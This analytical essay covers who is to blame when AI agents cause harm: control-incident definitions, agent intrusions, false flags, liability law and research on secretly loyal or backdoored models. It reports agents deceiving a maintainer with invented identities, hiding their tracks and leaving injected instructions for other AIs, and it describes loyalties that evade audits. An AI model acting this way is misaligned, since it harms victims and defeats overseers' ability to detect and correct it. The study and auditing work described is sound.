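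Withdrawing a model is harder to do as a precaution, because it affects everyone who uses it. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper from the think tank Carnegie Europe, describes a US export-control order that required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, which in effect disabled the models for all customers. But suppose that withdrawing a model costs $10 million and, if the model is disloyal, prevents a loss of $500 million. Withdrawal is then worthwhile whenever the chance of disloyalty exceeds 2%. A responder can therefore have good reason to act on a diagnosis that is probably wrong, as long as they keep investigating the other possible explanations.

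Those at fault may also try to influence the diagnosis. An operator who ordered an attack would want responders to conclude that the agent chose it, and a vendor may blame a customer's instructions rather than its own training. Even if the excuse later fails in court, it gives the culprit time while responders believe it.

### What counts as a control incident

The US government's guidance on these events singles out one of the four causes. The national standards institute (NIST), an intelligence agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency (CISA) jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on 16 October 2026. The document sets out ten voluntary practices and uses the term "super intelligence" where most people would write "advanced AI".

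In a control incident, an agent breaches its operator's limits. These may be explicit or implicit, and are meant either to define the task or to maintain human oversight. An event can count as a control incident even if nobody outside the organisation was harmed. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

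An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary ordered it. A footnote gives two examples, prompt injection (hijacking an agent with planted text) and intentional backdoors (training a model to misbehave under particular conditions). The agencies class the resulting actions as instructed and don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

This makes sense if the aim is to pick out failures of the model itself. If a stranger takes over an agent, the fix is mostly ordinary security work, but an agent that breaks its limits unprompted may do so again wherever it runs. However, the definition splits the cases in the bottom row of the table into two groups. A harmful tendency that emerged by accident in training can cause a control incident, while the same tendency counts as instructed if somebody planted it. The two may produce identical behaviour,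 and an investigator would probably need the model's training history to tell them apart.

An outsider can't apply the definition without the operator's records. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that agents had broken in, but it couldn't find out what their operator had told them to do. It couldn't tell whether it was the victim of a control incident or a crime until OpenAI came forward.

The agencies, however, intended the definition mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and those organisations have the prompts and logs. OpenAI could have applied the definition to the July attack within days. The guidance also advises these organisations to set up channels for reports from affected third parties, which would help a victim who already suspects a particular developer.

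This reply is largely convincing, but it has two gaps. First, the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents, but a company that rents a model usually has only its own prompts, not the training history. Second, victims who don't know whose agent harmed them can't use the reporting channel, which is one reason researchers have proposed tracing protocols.

### The maintainer's side

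The person affected may not even know that an AI was involved. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* gives more detail about its July 2026 tests, in which an agent used false identities to press a software maintainer. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so there were fewer than 19 separate decisions to misbehave.

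That agent researched the project's maintainers, then invented people to approach one of them. When somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer could reasonably have suspected a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or a persistent nuisance, but would have been unlikely to guess that a British government body was running a safety test.

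The maintainer made the right decision anyway, because it depended on the code and not on who had sent it. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, which also worked even though they didn't know who was behind it. Further steps would have been harder. Blocking the accounts might only have led the agent to create new ones, and a police investigation would have looked for people who didn't exist.

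Again, only the operator could stop the agent. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff ended every run within about an hour, then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

Even with complete records, the institute would need to interpret the definition of a control incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. The deception probably still counts as a control incident, because a ban on deceiving strangers is a fair example of an implicit limit. But someone could argue that an operator who provides internet access, demands a result and states no limits has given at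 least some permission.

An agent also left instructions where it expected other AI systems to follow them. If a stranger's coding assistant had done so, its actions would count as instructed under the footnote's definition, even though no human had given the instructions. Engineers who then closed the injection route would still have to deal with the agent that left them.

### When the victim is a government

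These mistakes could be much more dangerous between rival states. Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of Hugging Face. Within a few days, the ministry's investigators would know that a large group of AI agents had carried out the attack, and they might know the name of a machine belonging to an American company. The company would call a week after the attack ended to say that a test had gone wrong.

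The call would be truthful, but a denial without evidence proves little. Independent support for OpenAI's account came only on 26 August, 44 days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. The investigators relied on records that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important beyond what they noted. That is reasonable evidence for most readers, but a government deciding whether to retaliate might not wait six weeks for it, or trust it when it came.

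A government could also make the opposite mistake and accept a false excuse. If a rival country's agents cause nine accidental intrusions a year and its government orders a tenth, "our agent malfunctioned" is true nine times out of ten, and the deliberate attack can be mistaken for another accident. Companies are right to disclose accidents, but each honest disclosure makes the excuse a little more believable the next time.

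The victim can reduce this advantage by demanding in either case that the other side stop the agents, hand over the records and repair the damage. A government that had ordered the attack would find it hard to hand over the records, but an innocent government might too if its company's records contain trade secrets.

The third danger is a false flag, an operation disguised as another party's work. One way to do this is to run agents on other people's accounts, as the agent that Symantec captured did. OpenAI's agents also used Hugging Face users' login details and stored material in another customer's account, though nobody had planned to frame these people. An intelligence service could do the same on purpose, using accounts from a country it wanted to implicate.

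An attacker could also make a deliberate attack look like a runaway experiment. Hugging Face noticed that its intruder appeared to use software built for security research. In July that software was there because the intrusion really did come from a test, but anyone can run it, including a state that wants to disguise an attack. An attacker could also hijack a rival's agent, and the rival's own records would then show the attack leaving its systems. If the agent were American, the US definition would require officials to describe its actions as "instructed", which a foreign government could easily hear as a confession.

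Experts disagree about how much AI adds to the ordinary difficulty of tracing an attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that identity, authorship and accountability become much harder to trace when a few people act through very many machines. They think security frameworks that assume human adversaries and identifiable operators are already under strain. Their main example, the forum Moltbook, is imperfect because outsiders learned from its leaked database how few people were behind its agents.

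Chocron and colleagues are more optimistic, and trust ordinary investigation to handle individual incidents. Anthropic's attribution of an espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group supports their view, at least for readers who trust its unpublished evidence. So does the speed with which OpenAI and Hugging Face compared notes. But Anthropic has also concluded that state hackers have lost their skill advantage. If that is right, a sophisticated attack is no longer much evidence that a state was behind it.

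These positions are easier to reconcile if one separates who operated an agent from whether anyone ordered what it did. Investigators with a vendor's help can often identify the operator. They will have more trouble convincing a hostile government that nobody ordered the attack, and in a crisis that could matter more than identifying the operator.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of failures in the United States led to a public argument about whether AI was to blame. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* lists Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines and the National Security Agency among those affected. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded aircraft across the country for more than four hours.

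Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News, "I believe that it’s the SI." A viewer could easily have thought he meant that an AI had attacked the country. But according to Tangermann (2026) in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, Mullin also told reporters on 17 November that he was 98 percent certain it wasn't a cyberattack. He blamed new technology running on top of very old computer systems.

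Tangermann relays a third explanation for the outages, which the *Washington Sun* attributes to banking and NSA sources who spoke to Congress. AI models had been finding serious security flaws so quickly that organisations rushed to install repairs, and the repairs overloaded their systems. On this account, AI caused the outages only indirectly, because organisations were hurrying to protect themselves from it.

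The affected companies' explanations fit this only loosely. Microsoft said that a network change had exposed a defect in an earlier fix, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) concludes that the outages probably weren't connected. The affected organisations and the authorities reported no evidence of a coordinated attack. This is some evidence against an attack, although some of the Mexican agencies also reported no sign of a breach after Gambit had described breaches of their systems.

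Some senators were unwilling to rely on such assurances. AND Magazine's *Part 2*, a newsletter opinion piece, reports that Senator Jack Reed called for an independent investigation of the grounding of flights, and that all 13 Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee demanded to know its root cause.

Their question matters in practice because the competing explanations call for nearly opposite responses. If attackers are exploiting flaws, organisations should install repairs faster and accept some breakdowns. If hurried repairs are causing the breakdowns, organisations should slow down and test more, which gives any real attackers more time.

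## Can an operator escape blame by saying the AI acted on its own?

An operator whose AI agent caused damage may try to avoid paying for it or being punished by saying that the AI acted on its own. How well this works depends on what the law requires the other side to prove.

### Why the excuse has force

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who "knowingly" or "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and an operator who never asked for a break-in can deny doing either. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, predicts in the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) that prosecutors would struggle to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that ran it. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September 2026 that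 the bureau needed to go after people who created models "with the intention to commit a criminal act".

Prosecutors must infer intent from messages, motives and behaviour, and juries often convict on that evidence. With an AI agent, the most useful message is the prompt, and the operator may have the only copy. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig argues in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that much of what people call autonomy is an agent filling gaps in its instructions, and that outsiders find the two hard to tell apart. An operator who ordered an attack can exploit this difficulty by claiming the AI acted on its own. But the requirement to prove intent also protects operators who ordered no attack, and without it some people would go to prison for their software's mistakes.

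### One break-in, three theories of liability

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out what a rival pays its suppliers. The agent finds a password the rival left exposed, logs into the rival's system, copies the contracts and crashes the server, which costs the rival $40,000 in sales. The owner says she expected the agent to search public web pages. Something similar happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching public healthcare spending broke into an Australian Medicare statistics service.

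A prosecutor who alleges an intentional wrong has to show that the owner meant the agent to get in without permission. The rival can also sue under the hacking law, which allows private claims for losses of at least $5,000, according to the US law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The rival would have to prove intent too, but only to the civil standard of "more likely than not", while the prosecutor would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. In the worked example earlier, learning that the victim was a business rival raised the chance that the agent was directed from 30% to 63%. That might be enough for the rival, but it is far too low for the prosecutor. Courts also dislike deciding cases on probability alone, and the owner's lawyers would dispute the initial 30%.

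The rival could instead allege recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, or negligence. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. None of these depends on whether the owner ordered the break-in. The court would ask what access she gave the agent, whether it needed approval before logging into anything, and what she knew about similar incidents. Her settings and emails could show most of this. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, compares such cases to a tiger escaping from an unlocked cage, because the tiger's owner didn't intend the harm but knew it could happen.

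What counts as reasonable also changes over time. In 2024, the shop's owner could have said that nobody expects a research agent to break into a server. After the incidents of 2026, that argument is much less convincing.

Under strict liability, an operator would have to pay if her agent caused a loss, however careful she had been. Manufacturers already face something close to this for defective products, and *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley wants AI developers to face the same standard. A claimant would still have to prove that the product was defective, and the claim would fall mainly on the developer. Dickinson Wright suggests that operators are already exposed, because an influential summary of US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. But calling the agent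 an instrument doesn't establish that its user was at fault, just as a driver isn't automatically liable for a crash if the car's brakes fail without warning.

| Theory | What the other side must prove about the shop's owner | Must they prove she directed the break-in? | What "the AI did it" achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional wrong | She meant the agent to enter without permission | Yes | A complete answer, if the court believes it |
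| Recklessness | She knew of a serious risk and ran it anyway | No | Little, unless she was unaware of the risk |
| Negligence | She failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the loss | No | Little, unless nobody could have foreseen the act |
| Strict liability | Her agent caused the loss | No | Nothing |

### California's ban on the defence

California has banned this defence in civil cases. Under California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The ban therefore covers both vendors and operators. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. An official summary, California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), describes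 the ban as applying to civil actions, so it doesn't stop a defendant in a criminal trial from using the defence.

Under the ban, claimants still have to prove every element of their case, and defendants can raise any other defence. Defendants can also present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how far other people were at fault. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that courts might read an earlier version of the bill as excluding such evidence. The California Legislature (2025) amended the bill on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence it affected.

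So the shop's owner can't defend herself in a California civil court by saying that the agent acted autonomously. She can still argue that a stranger hijacked the agent, or that nobody could have foreseen a research agent breaking into a server, which is nearly the same as saying it acted autonomously. If the rival sues her for deliberate hacking, she can presumably still deny ordering it, because the rival has to prove intent. The statute's wording doesn't settle how far she can use the agent's own choices to support that denial.

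The ban may do more to prevent a future excuse than to change the outcome of existing cases. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the earlier version of the bill, found no example of a defendant succeeding with this defence and gave one example of an attempt. Air Canada refused to honour a bereavement discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger, and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

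### Tests of the excuse in 2026

In June 2026, a German court similarly held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which it called "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google and Air Canada were both held responsible for words that appeared on their own services, in systems they had set up to provide information to the public. It is harder to hold an operator responsible for a break-in by its agent, because hacking isn't usually the service the operator set out to provide.

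A closer case, reported by Dickinson Wright, is a lawsuit against OpenAI by LASST, a nonprofit, under California's computer-crime and unfair competition laws. LASST argues that OpenAI can't avoid the consequences "just by claiming that 'an AI did it.'" OpenAI is contesting the suit, and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards. These points may help show that OpenAI took care, but computer-crime laws generally require knowing or intentional conduct. If the court requires proof that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, LASST will still have to provide it, despite California's ban on the autonomy defence.

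In Congress, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed to reduce what prosecutors must prove. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 1 October 2026). According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage. It would also cover developers who fail to add reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

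Software can't be reckless in the legal sense, so a court would have to decide whose recklessness counts. Hawley presumably means the operator's, since MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as writing that he wanted to make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, prosecutors could convict the shop's owner without showing that she ordered the break-in. In November 2026, Dickinson Wright still described the proposal as a bill.

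At least one large AI vendor is trying to move the cost onto operators. According to Dickinson Wright, its updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract can settle whether the vendor or the operator ultimately pays, but it generally can't remove the rights of a victim who never signed it.

### When the operator is a state

Under Article 8 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has interpreted "control" strictly. In 1986, it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that this did not make the contras' abuses American acts, because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations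 in which the abuses occurred.

The commission wrote Article 8 with people in mind. If an intelligence service runs an AI agent itself, the more relevant rule is probably that a state is responsible for its own organs even when they exceed their instructions. The government would therefore probably remain responsible if the agent exceeded its instructions, although international courts have yet to settle how these rules apply to AI.

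The excuse works better when a private company runs the agent. Australia could hold the United States responsible under Article 8 for the intrusion into its Medicare service only by showing that American officials had instructed, directed or controlled OpenAI's conduct. Proof that OpenAI had ordered its agent to break in wouldn't be enough. Australia could also rely on a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state, but it would then have to prove what American officials knew.

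### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally answer for a machine because they can control it, or at least predict what it will do. But a machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either of them for those acts, and that the machine couldn't be held responsible either, so nobody could.

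One reply is that the operator is to blame for deploying the agent. The shop's owner couldn't predict which server her agent would enter, but she could predict that an unsupervised agent with broad access might do something of the kind, and she chose to run it. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a similar idea from Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, who want to classify AI systems much as medieval English law classified animals, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. They compare a city's advice chatbot to a Pomeranian and an AI that prioritises emergency patients to a pit bull. Both have owners who are responsible for them, unlike foxes and wolves.

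This reply covers the careless operator, but not one who took every sensible precaution. If that operator's agent still causes harm, the gap remains. Perhaps we can accept this as long as someone compensates the victim, since many ordinary accidents are nobody's fault.

A dishonest operator can also exploit this reply. Careless deployment is a lesser wrong than ordering an attack and usually carries a lighter punishment, so someone who ordered the break-in can confess to carelessness to reduce their punishment, even when they can't avoid it entirely. The comparison with animals also assumes that the victim can find the owner, which victims of AI agents often can't.

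### Whom people blame

Judges and juries rely partly on ordinary intuitions about who caused what. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, measured these intuitions in five studies. British and American participants read about an AI that stole millions from a bank's accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. They rated, from 0 to 100, how far Brown and the AI had each caused the loss and how much blame each deserved. In the second study, about 160 people read one of three versions. (The paper's figures for the sample disagree slightly.)

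| What Brown asked for | Causality: Brown | Causality: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, by breaking into the bank's accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Money, quickly | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Nothing; he only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Brown's blame was 37 points lower when he didn't mention the crime, and barely lower still when he asked for nothing at all. An operator who wants a crime committed may therefore avoid much of the blame by naming only the goal. But Brown still received some blame. In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles: the AI asked for money and a human chose to hack the bank. The human's blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice.

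Blame also varied with how the AI was described. In one study, participants read that a language model planned the theft and a separate tool carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his blame averaged 28, compared with 50 in the version with a single AI, although he did the same thing in both. A defence lawyer might exploit this by describing an agent as a chain of components. However, the two figures come from separate samples, with average ages of about 45 and 38, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap.

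Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to the responsibility gap because participants continued to hold humans responsible. But Matthias was asking whether it is fair to blame the operator, and a survey can only measure whether people do so.

The bigger limitation for real cases is that participants were told exactly who had decided on the theft. Jurors would have only Brown's account and perhaps an incomplete log. The study shows how much an operator gains if people believe the excuse, but not how many people would believe it.

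### Do vague orders encourage cheating?

The experiments by Köbis and colleagues test whether people take advantage of vague instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report ten die rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a program in one of three ways. Each roll paid one to six cents, depending on the number reported. People who set a dial between accuracy and profit were far less honest than those who wrote explicit rules. Those who chose example data to train the program fell in between, and about half of them picked the honest examples.

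In a second experiment, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. The results for those who used it were very similar. The researchers had expected more people to delegate when they could be vague, but about half delegated whichever method they were offered. So participants don't seem to have sought out the chance to be vague, although they used it when they had it.

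People who wrote free-form instructions reported asking for cheating about as often as those who wrote explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more often than they asked human helpers. People seem to be tempted more by the chance to avoid spelling out the dishonest act than by having a machine carry it out.

Real operators mostly write prompts, so the written instructions may be a better guide to their behaviour than the dial. But a prompt such as "generate money quickly" is about as vague as the dial. The stakes were also tiny, since someone who reported ten sixes would earn 60 cents, compared with an average of 35 cents for honest reports. Larger rewards might tempt more people, while the prospect of prison or of seriously hurting someone would deter many. The experiments don't show how many operators would order a crime this way, but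 they give lawmakers a reason to worry that excusing vague instructions would encourage people to write them.

### The cost of removing the excuse

Under strict liability, an operator could not avoid paying compensation by giving vague orders. Courts would also not have to decide whether the operator directed the AI or it acted on its own, which the evidence may not show. But careful operators would have to pay as well.

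Suppose 1,000 shops run AI agents with reasonable care, and each year ten of the agents still cause $40,000 of damage each. Under negligence, the victims bear the whole $400,000 because no shop was careless. Under strict liability, the shops bear it, at $400 each if they share the cost through insurance. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. It seems inadequate here, since the shops chose to run the agents and profit from them, while the victims did neither.

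However, a $400 premium that is trivial for a bank might stop a volunteer from using an agent to fix free software. Insurers may also struggle to set the premium, because one flaw in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Keith reports that the experts considered mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law that covers nuclear accidents.

Compensation alone won't deter an operator who expects to make more from the rival's contracts than the $40,000 in damages, so criminal penalties are still needed. But a careful operator can't insure against prison. So it seems fairest to make operators pay for harm whether or not they directed it, and to punish only those who were reckless or intended it.

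In a criminal court, someone who ordered an attack could still try to pass as merely careless. In civil cases, US courts can sometimes let a jury assume that records a party deliberately destroyed would have hurt that party's case. That would make it riskier for an operator to wipe the agent's machines after an attack, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. A careful operator could avoid the problem by keeping the logs.

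## Can an AI model be made to serve one person in secret?

An operator who directs an agent has to send it a message, which may survive in a prompt or a vendor's log. Someone who could alter the model itself could give it a secret loyalty instead, and might not need to send a message. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar compare a secretly loyal AI system to a spy, who seems to work for one employer while working for another.

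Researchers have built small models with a narrow secret loyalty, and questioning the models mostly failed to expose it. Nobody has publicly shown that a leading model could have a loyalty broad enough to serve one person's interests in all its work.

### An order that nobody has to give

A private instruction affects only the agents that one operator sets up, whereas a secret loyalty is part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so the loyalty reaches every customer.

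Suppose a city council uses an AI agent to rank bids for a building contract, and an engineer at the company that developed the model has secretly made it favour his brother's construction firm. The vendor's log contains the council's prompt asking for the best bid, the bids, and a plausible ranking with the brother's firm on top. The brother didn't have to contact the agent, and may not know that the council uses AI. Tracing the agent to its operator would lead to the council, which did nothing wrong, and a full record of the council's instructions would contain no order to favour anyone.

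*A research agenda for secret loyalties* sorts loyalties by how often they affect what the model does and how much they leave to its judgement. A narrow loyalty might only make the engineer's model add a few points whenever the firm's name appears. With a broad one, the model would look for ways to help the firm in any task, and might advise a planning department against a rule that would raise the firm's costs.

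A developer could also declare a loyalty in its published rules for the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with a declared loyalty, but they can't do much about one nobody knows of.

### Who could plant one

Forethought's report considers an executive at a leading AI developer the most likely culprit, though it also mentions government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* says insiders are well placed because senior executives and technical leads can reach the training systems and use versions of the models that have few safety limits, and they may be able to get round the company's monitoring. Ordinary customers can't do any of this. Anyone can alter a model that is free to download, but they have to persuade other people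 to use the altered copy.

In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to make a prominent model secretly loyal to one person without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work. This protection depends on people doing the work. Davidson and his co-authors worry about an executive who has replaced most researchers with obedient AI systems. The executive could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. The loyalty might eventually reach models that governments and armies rely on, although no human apart from the executive had worked on it.

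Some of this replacement has begun. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold within six months. The executive would need people to stop reviewing what AI writes, and these figures don't show that they have.

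*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that an attacker will wait until AI systems can train their successors largely by themselves. Even then, developers keep training their models, including after release, so they might erase a loyalty planted partway through without ever knowing it was there.

### Does later training remove it?

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) is the best-known demonstration that a planted behaviour can survive safety training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then gave the models the standard safety training of the time. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers), reinforcement learning (earning rewards for good answers)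 and adversarial training (practising on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that adversarial training can hide such a behaviour instead of removing it. So a developer who retrains a suspect model and then gets clean test results can't be sure that the behaviour is gone.

Forethought's report cites sleeper agents as proof that AI systems can hide their true goals until they can act on them. This claim seems too strong, since a fixed response to a date is closer to a reflex than to a goal. Researchers later found that a linear probe, a simple statistical test of a model's internal activity, could detect these sleeper agents. Lamerton and Roger point out that nobody knows whether such probes would work on models whose training makes them harder to detect.

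### What auditors have managed to find

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published the results of a blind auditing game. One team trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to get high ratings from the automated scorers used in its training, even by exploiting their mistakes. Four other teams tried to identify the aim. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Because only one team was limited to prompts, this is weak evidence that prompts alone aren't enough. However, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later game, about models that deliberately underperform, gave similar evidence.

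Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

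Lamerton and Roger studied secret loyalty specifically. Their models behaved normally with nearly everyone, but encouraged users with certain extreme views to commit acts that would benefit one politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to trigger it.

The newest method, from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), is to train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while changing only a small part of its weights. A model that already has the behaviour hidden in it picks it up more easily than one that doesn't.

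| Audit | What the auditor needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues: conversation only | Ordinary chat access | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: best tool | Chat access, plus a way to make the model continue raw text | Found it in 58.0% of runs |
| Lamerton and Roger: questioning, beneficiary unknown | Prompts, and control over how the model's reply begins | 0% of answers revealed the loyalty |
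| Lamerton and Roger: questioning, beneficiary known | The same, plus the right name | 0 to 17% of answers, depending on the method and model |
| Lamerton and Roger: screening the training data | The training data | Between a third and 71% of the examples rated most worrying were planted ones |
| Kane and colleagues | Permission to retrain the model, a guess at the behaviour, and an ordinary model for comparison | Told all seven models tested from the ordinary one |

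Results in *AuditBench* varied widely around these averages. Using conversation alone, the agent identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it identified models that gave in to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Averaged across the tools, the success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the model. The researchers also used some of the secretly loyal models while developing their tools, which may have inflated the results. But the investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better.

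Tools that examined the models' internal activity did worse than the best tools that only varied the prompts. One of them, meant to make a model more honest, often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have and reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%. An auditor who gets a confession of loyalty this way should therefore be slow to accuse the supposed beneficiary.

*AuditBench* included some models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with them. When a tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they repeatedly produced users who worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

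The zeros in Lamerton and Roger's results look hopeless for auditors, and in one respect they are. They held for every questioning method and every model, even when the auditor knew what set the loyalty off. But the rates are shares of answers, not of whole audits. In the three main models, direct questions about the right politician produced a revealing answer 10 to 17% of the time. At 10%, fifty independent answers would include at least one revealing answer 99.5% of the time. So an auditor who suspects the right person has a reasonable chance of exposing the loyalty by persistence. (The rate fell to about 3% or less in models where planted examples made up a smaller share of the training data.)

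An auditor would have a manageable list of people to whom a model might be secretly loyal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training systems. Lamerton and Roger think a thorough search would also have to cover the conditions that might activate the loyalty. With 100 possible conditions and 20 automated conversations for each combination of name and condition, 25 names require 50,000 conversations and 2,000 names require 4 million. Many of these conversations would produce false alarms. When the automated auditor was given both the politician and the condition, even the smallest ordinary model, which had no loyalty training, gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of conversations.

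Screening the training data doesn't require guessing a name. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random examples from each dataset. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven highest-rated examples were planted. When about 3% was planted, one of the three highest-rated examples was. On average, the screener would have caught roughly a third to a half of the planted examples in each sample, and catching one is enough to start an investigation. But the planted examples openly encouraged extreme acts. Other research has shown that innocuous-looking data can also pass on a behaviour, and a screener might miss it.

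Kane and colleagues' results are promising because their method worked where ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to separate altered models from normal ones. It also doesn't require the auditor to know what activates the behaviour. However, the seven *AuditBench* models they tested did not include the secretly loyal one, and they didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor looking for a loyalty would presumably still have to guess whom it serves.

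### Accident or design?

Kane and colleagues also found behaviours that nobody is known to have planted. Qwen3.6, a model anyone can download, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training restricted to 5% of the adjustable weights produced 64% of the effect of unrestricted training on this habit, but none of the effect on two control behaviours. The test responds to a hidden behaviour whether someone planted it or it arose by chance.

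*Conditional misalignment* describes harmful behaviour that appears only in certain contexts, much like a sleeper agent's, but that the model picked up incidentally from its training data. Auditors who find a model secretly pursuing a goal may therefore often be unsure whether somebody planned it or it resulted from a fault in training.

In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, searched for Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to the research agenda, xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. That explanation is plausible, and the searches were visible to users, which a careful plotter would have avoided. But a company that had planted the behaviour could offer the same explanation.

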